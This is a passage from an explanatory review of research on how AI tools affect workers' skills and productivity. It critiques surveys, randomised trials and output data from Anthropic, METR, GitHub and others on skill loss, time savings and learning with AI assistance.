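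Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a commentary on the study, cites another result from the study's appendix. The average correlation between benefit and harm was 0.20 when people spoke from experience and 0.07 when they were speculating (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The commentary concludes that people discover the harms of AI through use rather than foreseeing them. That may be right, but heavy users have also had more chance to run into both good and bad effects, which would produce the same difference. Each person gave only one interview, so the data can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

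### Teachers and tradespeople

Among teachers, 24% had seen signs of cognitive atrophy, about three times the average, as had 19% of academics and 16% of students. Only 4% of tradespeople had seen any, although 45% had learned something with AI's help, a rate that only students exceeded. Self-employed researchers and people without a job showed a similar pattern.

Anthropic suggests that AI helps people most when they choose to learn, and that they are more likely to use it as a shortcut in schools and universities. One South Korean respondent felt ashamed of getting excellent grades by memorising AI's answers. A lawyer in India who had been afraid of maths since school used AI to start learning trigonometry again, without being graded.

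The explanation is plausible, but the way the study counted people may exaggerate the contrast. A teacher might see a hundred students and can report a decline after noticing it in only a few, while an electrician mostly reports on their own experience. Electricians also do the main part of their job by hand, so AI rarely takes away the practice that keeps them good at it.

It is hard to say which group office workers resemble, because they may want to learn but have deadlines, and AI can do the central part of their job. Lawyers are probably the closest comparison among the occupations Anthropic singles out. Nearly half had encountered unreliable answers themselves, but they also had the highest rate of better decisions thanks to AI.

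### How far to trust the interviews

Anthropic acknowledges two problems with the interviews. They covered only current Claude users, so people who had tried AI and given it up are missing. People also described their hopes before saying what would go against them, which could have made them dwell on the positive side and could have encouraged them to name fears that mirrored their hopes.

Some percentages depend on which part of the interview the classifiers analyzed. In answers to the question about fears, 27% of people raised unreliability, compared with 37% across whole interviews. The figure for atrophy barely changed, at 16% and 17%.

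Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Claude and tells participants that it will use their responses to improve its models and services as well as for research. The company published many unflattering answers, so there is no sign that it hid bad news. People may be more polite about AI when an AI is asking. A subtler risk is that Claude both conducted the interviews and sorted the answers, so any tendency to miss a certain kind of complaint would affect all 80,508 interviews.

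### Anthropic's own engineers

The study of Anthropic's staff covers far fewer people but includes more detail on how their work had changed. In August 2025, the 132 engineers and researchers estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Their estimates for a year earlier were 28% and 20%. One in seven thought that Claude had more than doubled their productivity. Respondents also said that 27% of their work with Claude, such as building data dashboards or tidying up badly structured code, would not have been done without it. For most kinds of task, they reported spending a little less time and producing considerably more.

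These figures are less precise than they look. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the study, asked people to remember how much of their work had involved AI a year earlier and to choose a range, such as 20–40%. About half of the respondents had answered a notice in the company's chat channels, and people with strong opinions about Claude are more likely to answer such a notice. The rest were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly.

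Anthropic also had records of its engineers' work, which show that the number of code changes each completed per day rose by 67% when they adopted the coding agent Claude Code. In a sample of 200,000 sessions from February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose on average from about 10 to 21, while human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session. This fits the engineers' impression that they were getting less practice, but it doesn't show whether they had become worse at coding.

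Some workers who feared their skills would atrophy explained how it might happen. One said that engineers who track down a bug by hand learn how the system works, because they read a lot of code and documentation irrelevant to the bug. When Claude finds the bug directly, they learn much less. Another said that people learn a task by solving an easy version and then struggling with a harder one, and that Claude lets them skip this process.

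Both examples are closer to never-skilling than to atrophy, though the people describing them may have years of experience. Software engineers have to keep learning new systems, and Claude cuts that learning short. A security engineer gave an example of why the learning matters. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and it took experience to see the problem.

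Some engineers accepted losing skills because they expected to recover them or never to need them again. One said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. Another missed being absorbed in reorganising code, but was so much more productive that they would "gladly give that up".

Others had gained abilities that seemed to make up for the loss. Several said they could now work on parts of a software system that they would once have been scared to touch. One engineer, who normally worked on the parts of a program that users don't see, built a complex interface that surprised the company's designers. "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it," the engineer told them. This gain in assisted performance is worth a lot to the company, but without Claude the engineer would be no better at building interfaces than before, unless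 they had learned something along the way.

Some people now took most of their questions to Claude instead of a colleague, which was a further loss that no test of an individual's skill would detect. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to them less often, but thought the juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

### Surveys of the public and of workers

In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic's survey series, the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). Of 20 possible harms, job loss worried the most people (64%), followed by cognitive dependency (56%), in which reliance on AI leaves people unable to think for themselves. People who used AI at work every day were less likely to worry about cognitive dependency (46%) than those who never used it at work (62%).

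The survey also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with a third of those who didn't worry. Roughly 11% of Americans expected significant disruption and worried about dependency, while 15% expected it but didn't worry. More than half of those who expected significant disruption were therefore unconcerned about depending on AI.

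Anthropic concludes that people mostly fear a dependency they have not yet experienced. Another possibility is that people who fear dependency avoid it by using AI less. The disruption people would face without AI measures how much they rely on it, not whether they have lost skills. Many accountants would struggle without spreadsheets but could still add up a column of figures by hand.

Workers were more positive in the CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll from the third quarter of 2026. SurveyMonkey reports that 68% of workers who use AI say it has saved them time, 56% feel more confident in their skills and 45% think it has improved their critical thinking. Among daily users, the figures are 84%, 73% and 60%. These answers don't measure how well anyone works without AI, so they add little support to the poll's claim of "no signs of overreliance". Workers may feel more confident because they have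 become more skilled, or because they are taking credit for what the AI does.

Workers in the same poll were much more cautious about junior staff. Only 9% thought juniors should be free to use AI without restrictions, and 35% would ban them from using it. The 35% figure is hard to interpret because 37% of the workers in the poll never use AI, and some of them may object to anyone using it.

### What health workers fear

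In the United States, 70% of nurses and 77% of doctors worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news report in Nature. The figures match those in Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which the polling company Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March 2026.

The question, though, was "How concerned are you about deskilling?", and 68% of patients said they were concerned too. Few patients have clinical skills to lose, so respondents were presumably thinking of clinicians in general. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many doctors and nurses fear losing their own skills.

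The samples are also small. The margin of error is about six percentage points for the doctors and seven for the nurses, so the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a medical reference that clinicians use to check AI's answers, so it has a reason to emphasise the risks of relying on AI alone.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that more doctors were concerned about AI leading to a loss of skills in others than in themselves. Of the 1,163 physicians who answered in January and February 2026, 70% were concerned about medical students and residents, 40% about their colleagues and 28% about themselves. Concern about their own skills was more common among doctors with less than ten years in practice (35%) than among those with more than thirty (21%).

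### Why the results differ so much

The surveys put concern about lost ability anywhere from 17% to 77%:

| Survey | Who answered | What they were concerned about | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic interviews | Claude users | Cognitive atrophy, if they brought it up | 17% |
| Anthropic Public Record | US public | Being unable to think without AI | 56% |
| Wolters Kluwer | US doctors | Deskilling from over-reliance | 77% |
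| Wolters Kluwer | US nurses | Deskilling from over-reliance | 70% |
| American Medical Association | US doctors | Loss of skills in trainees | 70% |
| American Medical Association | US doctors | Loss of their own skills | 28% |

The interviews produced the lowest figure partly because the interviewer didn't suggest any fears. People answering an open question mention only the worries that come to mind, and they may have others. A list reminds them of those, but it also makes it easy to tick a worry they had never thought about before.

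The share of workers reported as concerned also depends on how much concern pollsters require. In the Public Record, Anthropic counted everyone who chose anything above the lowest point on a five-point scale. The American Medical Association counted only the top two points and reported that 28% of doctors were concerned about their own skills. If it had used Anthropic's rule, the figure would have been 79%. The choice of cutoff changes the result more than any difference among respondents, including whether they use AI every day or never.

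The doctors' answers also varied with whose skills they were considering. One explanation is that most of them had learned medicine before generative AI arrived and thought that trainees were now missing the practice they had gotten. They would then be more worried about trainees never learning skills (never-skilling) than about doctors losing them (atrophy), which fits the greater concern among early-career doctors. But this doesn't explain why they worried more about their colleagues than about themselves, because a doctor's colleagues are, on average, about as experienced as the doctor. Some of them probably overestimate how well they will keep their own skills.

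### Why workers can't tell for themselves

Even a perfect poll would only show what people believe about their skills. People who use AI every day mostly see how well they work with it, so they may feel more competent as that work improves, even if they are getting worse at working without it. They also have to judge any change against their memory of how good they used to be.

People can also overestimate how much skill they have lost. An engineer who struggles through an hour of coding without Claude may conclude that the skill has gone, when a day of practice would bring it back. People who have read about skill loss may blame AI for an ordinary bad day.

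Workers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic notes that in a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, experienced developers overestimated how much AI had helped their productivity. Skill is harder to judge than speed because it changes slowly and can't be timed.

For the June 2026 report in its Economic Index series, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. The researchers sampled up to 20 sessions per person and calculated the share in which the person handed over a task with little input. Overall, 68% said they learned more with AI, and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. People who handed over more of their tasks were just as likely as others to say they were learning, and more likely to say their skills had gained value.

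This is evidence that heavy delegators don't feel they have stopped learning, but much weaker evidence about whether they actually have. Someone can learn many new facts from AI while getting worse at writing or coding without it. A skill can also become more valuable in the job market while a worker gets worse at it. Anthropic makes the same point and says the results don't rule out skill erosion.

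To find out whether someone has lost a skill, researchers have to test the person without AI before and after a period of relying on it. They also need a comparison group that didn't use AI, since people get better or worse at their jobs for other reasons. The endoscopy study that Lenharo describes at least meets the first requirement, since it tracked how often doctors found precancerous growths without AI before and after they began using it.

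## How much time and output the tools add

Researchers measure what AI adds by giving it to some people, withholding it from others and comparing their work. Economists began running these trials within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and at first they found large gains. Later trials gave more mixed results, and economists who study the output of whole firms and countries still find little sign of an effect from AI.

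### The early trials

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. The gap between strong and weak writers also narrowed. Two weeks later, the ChatGPT group was twice as likely as the others to report using it in their real jobs, according to Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), a blog post that reproduces the study's abstract.

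The writing tasks were fairly simple. In *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review for the International Labour Organization (ILO), Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) suspect that much of the time saved in trials like this came from people submitting the AI's text with few changes.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied how agents used the customer service assistant in their ordinary jobs. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Access to the assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by about 14%, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Skilled agents gained less than the average, and agents with the assistant were less likely to quit.

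In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied the use of AI on harder work at the Boston Consulting Group. The 758 consultants first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with that version and training materials on how to use it.

About half of the consultants worked on developing a new shoe, which involved 18 small tasks such as listing ideas and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would give the wrong answer if someone just pasted it in. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but details in the interview notes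 changed the conclusion.

| Boston Consulting Group experiment | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence rating | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

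On the shoe tasks, the consultants with AI were about 25% faster and did better work than those without it. On the brand case, they were also faster, and graders found their recommendations more coherent, but they were wrong about twice as often. The AI group that received training had the fewest correct answers, although the difference from the other AI group was small enough to be due to chance.

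In the brand case, skilled consultants working in their own field, with their bonuses partly at stake, often failed to notice when GPT-4 misled them. The researchers chose the case because GPT-4 would fail at it, so the result doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants in a normal week.

Programmers had AI tools earlier than most other workers. In June 2022 GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, launched Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code as a person types. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that Peng and colleagues found a speed-up of 56% when developers used Copilot to write a basic web server. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task, of the kind the company does, and found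 a speed-up of 21%.

In a large field trial at several firms, Cui and colleagues found that developers with a coding assistant completed more tasks in their normal work, and that the less experienced gained the most. Becker and colleagues cite three studies of real work with gains of 14% to 51%, but those studies counted lines of code, saved changes or sets of changes submitted for review. Such counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code for the same job, and a developer can split one change into three.

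### Why novices usually gained most

In all these settings except Google's, researchers found that weaker or less experienced workers gained more. The simplest explanation is that AI pulls everyone's work towards its own level. Suppose an AI draft would earn 6 out of 10 and people mostly hand it in as it is. Someone who would have scored 4 alone gains two points, someone who would have scored 6 gains nothing, and someone who would have scored 8 loses two. Choi and Schwarcz found roughly this pattern in law school exams, where the weakest students improved a great deal with AI and the strongest did worse.

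Weaker workers also follow AI's advice more often. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, in which the weakest fifth of agents adopted 39% of the AI's suggestions and the strongest fifth adopted 18%. The strongest agents presumably had less use for the suggestions because they already knew much of what the AI suggested.

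Some of the levelling may be an illusion. In the Boston Consulting Group study, researchers split AI users into a top and a bottom half by their scores on the first task, then compared how much each half improved. Some people land in the bottom half because they did unusually badly on the first task, and they would have improved on the next one without help. The same effect makes the top half's gain look smaller than it was.

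There are also exceptions, mostly in work where people have to judge or adapt what the AI gives them:

- Otis and colleagues gave small entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI adviser. Those whose businesses were already doing well benefited, while the weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed its advice.
- In telemarketing, Jia and colleagues studied a firm where AI found the likely customers and people did the persuading. The better salespeople gained, but the weaker ones could be left with too many hard cases.
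- Daniotti and colleagues estimated from GitHub data that AI raised developers' productivity by 2% to 4%. The gain went mainly to experienced developers, and those early in their careers had no clear benefit.
- When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers produced more and better work without it.

These cases fit a pattern described by Crowston and Bolici, who distinguish systems that narrow the gap between less and more skilled workers from systems that widen it. Most of the early trials used tasks where the AI's first answer was good enough, so a narrower gap is the expected result.

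### Developers who were slower with AI

Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, designed a trial in which padded code couldn't count as progress. They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code. The trial had three steps:

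1. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. The researchers assigned each task at random to allow AI or forbid it.
3. The developers did the work, usually while recording their screens, and reported how long it took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

When they could use AI, most developers chose a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. The researchers adjusted for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be, and calculated

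effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Developers in the trial took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken 48. Economists and machine learning experts who made forecasts from a description of the trial were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

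With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the speed-up the developers thought they had experienced. They predicted fairly accurately which tasks would take longest, so their misjudgment was specific to the effect of AI.

The screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time coding and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge of how each project did things. Developers could always choose not to use AI, so part of the slowdown must have come from using it when it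 didn't help.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result everywhere. They think the same tools could speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to help even experts on their own projects.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that its results are unreliable. The original developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

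The main problem with METR's (2026) study was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some of the most enthusiastic users refused to take part. Participants could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task took.

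METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these estimates, because the missing people and tasks are the ones where AI should help most. It also believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

Reliance on AI also makes trials of this kind harder to interpret, because they compare developers' performance with AI to their performance without it. If developers get slower at working by hand because they rarely do it any more, the measured speed-up will rise even if they work no faster with AI than before.

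### What agents could do by 2026

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate all of Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the job took 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes up to 64 copies of Claude working at a time. Some translated files, while others saw only the new code and were told to find mistakes in it. Sumner supervised by reading the output and, when he found a recurring mistake, changing the process that had produced it instead of fixing the code by hand.

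Early in the work, several copies of Claude interfered with each other's files, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused this. He merged the new version only after it had passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes over a million checks. His team later found and fixed 19 bugs that the translation had introduced. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That is about 700 working days instead of 11, a speed-up of about sixty times. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. But even if he overestimated the manual work by a factor of five, the speed-up would still be far larger than anything in METR's first trial, little more than a year earlier.

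The job suited AI unusually well because the old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and the tests could catch most errors without a person reading a million lines. Few office jobs have these advantages. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

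Sumner also says that his team would never have done the translation by hand, because that would have meant a year without new features. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. The project cost $165,000, took Sumner's attention, and made the program more stable, but it didn't save three years of engineers' time. It may still have been an excellent deal, but it was worth less than the sixty-fold figure suggests.

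METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026, asking about speed and value separately. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gap would make sense if people use AI for things that would have taken a long time but don't matter much, such as an interactive dashboard for data they could have checked in a plain table.

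Even the value figures may be too high. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

Because developers are reluctant to work without AI, researchers can compare one AI model with another instead. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and it can't show how either group would have done without AI. It does suggest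 that trials go out of date quickly, since switching to a newer model can make more difference than having any AI at all did in the early studies.

### How surveys measure time savings

Trials cover a few tasks and a few hundred people, so national figures come from surveys of workers. The Real-Time Population Survey, the source of several of the adoption figures above, asks everyone who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without it. People choose from ranges between less than one hour and more than four. The researchers count non-users as saving nothing, then divide the total hours saved by the total hours that all employed people worked.

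Generative AI saved 1.4% of US work hours in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The share reached 2.0% at the end of 2025 and 2.2% in the first quarter of 2026, and remained at 2.2% in the second quarter.

The national figure is the product of two others. About 40% of workers had used AI in the past week, and if each saved 5.4% of their hours, then

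0.40 × 5.4% ≈ 2.2% of all hours

For a user who works 40 hours a week, a 5.4% saving is about 2.2 hours. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the saving is about 52 minutes each.

The 5.4% comes from the survey's results for late 2024, when the national figure was 1.4%. Dividing the 2.2% for the second quarter of 2026 by the 39.2% of workers who used AI weekly at the time gives about 5.6%. The saving per user has hardly changed, and nearly all of the national increase comes from new users. This is surprising given how much the tools improved in those eighteen months. People who started later may have had less use for AI, which would hide larger gains among the early users. The survey's top answer, "more than four hours", would also hide some growth, because someone whose saving rose from five hours to fifteen would give the same answer both times.

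A saving of two hours a week is compatible with the 25% to 40% in the early trials, because the trials measured tasks where people were using AI, and workers spend most of their time on other things. In the second quarter of 2026, workers used AI during 6.3% of all work hours and estimated that it saved them another 2.2%. By that estimate, the same work would have taken 8.5% without AI, so AI cut the time for it by about a quarter, much as it did for the consultants developing a shoe.

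The series depends on people knowing how long their work would have taken without AI. In METR's first trial, experienced developers misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, on tasks they had just finished. The survey's lowest answer is also "less than one hour", so people can't report that AI slowed them down. Both problems push the estimate up, so the 2.2% is more likely to be too high than too low, except for the heaviest users.

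### Why the savings barely show up in output

Software is the best place to look for the missing output, because GitHub records each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

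Their estimates for people who adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) shrink at almost every step towards a finished product:

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
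| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its measured effects, although the economists matched developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks. The pattern is more reliable than any single figure, and it suggests that the 67% rise in code changes among Anthropic's engineers overstates how much more finished software they produced.

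Demirer and colleagues think human work is holding back the later stages. Someone still has to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and manage the release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and human effort is 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. For a single stage in which code and review have equal weight (a simplification), this gives

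output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code, review and output all start at 1, doubling the code without more review raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the researchers expect AI to take on more bottlenecks such as review as it improves.

Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four marketplaces the economists studied, and a larger share of new apps attract almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be helping more.

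AI companies may be an exception to the general pattern. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, but that its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. If the result is right, large gains can reach the final product at a firm whose staff use AI for most of their work.

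Workers often don't turn the time they save into more work. Merola and colleagues describe a survey of 5,512 South Korean workers by Suh and Oh, in which AI users saved 3.8% of their working time. Those who saved more time were only slightly more likely to report producing more. Some of the saved time went to other tasks, and some went to breaks and other leisure at work, whose share of working time rose by 1.3 percentage points. About 70% of a typical user's saving came from a single task, so most of the job took as long as before.

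Humlum and Vestergaard checked Danish workers' answers against official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their hours, but the economists found no effect on earnings or recorded hours within two years of ChatGPT's launch. The data end before most workers had access to capable agents, so they are weak evidence about 2026. They also don't measure output directly, and a worker could produce more without earning more or working fewer hours.

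Workers can also save time without speeding up work that depends on their colleagues. Early evidence on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, showed that people spent less time on email and drafting documents but that meetings didn't change. Finishing a report on Tuesday makes no difference to the firm if the committee doesn't meet until Friday. Song and colleagues found that software teams using Copilot produced more code but also had longer discussions about it.

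Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms were using AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They used it themselves for about an hour and a half a week on average, and a quarter didn't use it at all.

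Reports of "no difference" may partly reflect gains too small to notice. Merola and colleagues point out that many firms, especially smaller ones, have no good measure of what their staff produce, and a manager without one is unlikely to detect a gain of 2%. Small gains are also hard to detect in national statistics. The share of US work hours saved rose by about three quarters of a percentage point between late 2024 and mid-2026. Even if workers had turned every saved minute into output, that would have added only about half a point a year to productivity growth. Growth often varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

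## Whether people who practise with AI learn the skill

Since workers can't reliably judge their own skill, researchers have to test it. To find out whether people learn when they practise with AI, they usually take three steps:

1. They recruit people who have little or none of the skill.
2. They choose at random who may use AI during practice.
3. They test everyone without AI.

Because people are randomly assigned to practise with or without the AI, the two groups should be about equally able at the start, so a clear difference on the test probably comes from the AI. Work produced during practice isn't counted as learning, because it only shows how well people perform with help. These experiments mostly test for never-skilling, which means failing to learn a skill in the first place, and many of them take an hour or less.

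Some researchers have found that people learn less with AI, and others that they learn more. To compare tests scored differently, researchers express the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If one group scores 0.2 standard deviations higher than another, its average member does better than about 58% of the other group. At 0.4 the figure is about 66%, and at 0.75 it is about 77%.

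### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. All wrote Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that keeps printing the seconds while other parts of the program run. Half had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write a complete, correct solution. Everyone earned a flat $150 and was told to work as fast as possible. Immediately afterwards, they took a quiz on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

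Developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. AI did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

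Developers who used AI fell furthest behind on the debugging questions. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. Debugging is also the skill a developer needs most when checking code that AI has written.

Shen and Tamkin found it harder than they expected to keep people from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it, and after stricter warnings about 25% still did. They then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Many online experiments only ask people not to use AI, so some participants counted as working without it may have used it.

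The screen recordings also show how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 developers in the AI group into six patterns:

| Pattern | What the developers did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
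| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | Had AI write everything and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking AI to find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. This difference does not necessarily mean that AI does no harm as long as people ask for explanations.

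The comparison can't show that the way people used AI affected their scores, because the researchers randomly assigned who had AI but not how they used it. A strong programmer may need to ask only a conceptual question or two, and would have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone who is lost may paste one error after another into the chat. The developers who did this took the longest and scored the lowest, as one would expect if they were struggling from the start. The groups are also so small that one different person could change the 86% figure substantially. To test whether the pattern of use matters, researchers would have to assign the patterns at random.

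### Fractions, puzzles and school mathematics

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested many more people, 1,222 across three experiments, on simpler tasks. In the first experiment, adults recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems.

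People who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had not. The AI group skipped 20% of the problems, and the other group skipped 11%. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

The researchers acknowledge a flaw in this experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with AI could solve three without knowing how to add fractions. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

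In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with three easy problems before anyone had AI. The gap on the final problems shrank to 0.20 standard deviations, with people who had used AI solving 71% and the others 77%. The AI group skipped more problems (10% against 7%), but that difference could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern in their third experiment, on reading comprehension. With fractions, at least, the evidence that people did worse after using AI is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily.

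These adults had presumably learned fractions at school, so the result mostly reflects missed practice rather than a failure to learn a new skill. The people without AI worked through every problem and saw the correct solution whenever they got one wrong. The AI group could skip the work that would have refreshed their memory.

Liu and colleagues also asked how people had used the AI. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the group without AI solved 77%. The 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, although they had practised in much the same way as the group without it. That difference must come largely from the kind of people they were. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between patterns of use, including those in the Trio experiment.

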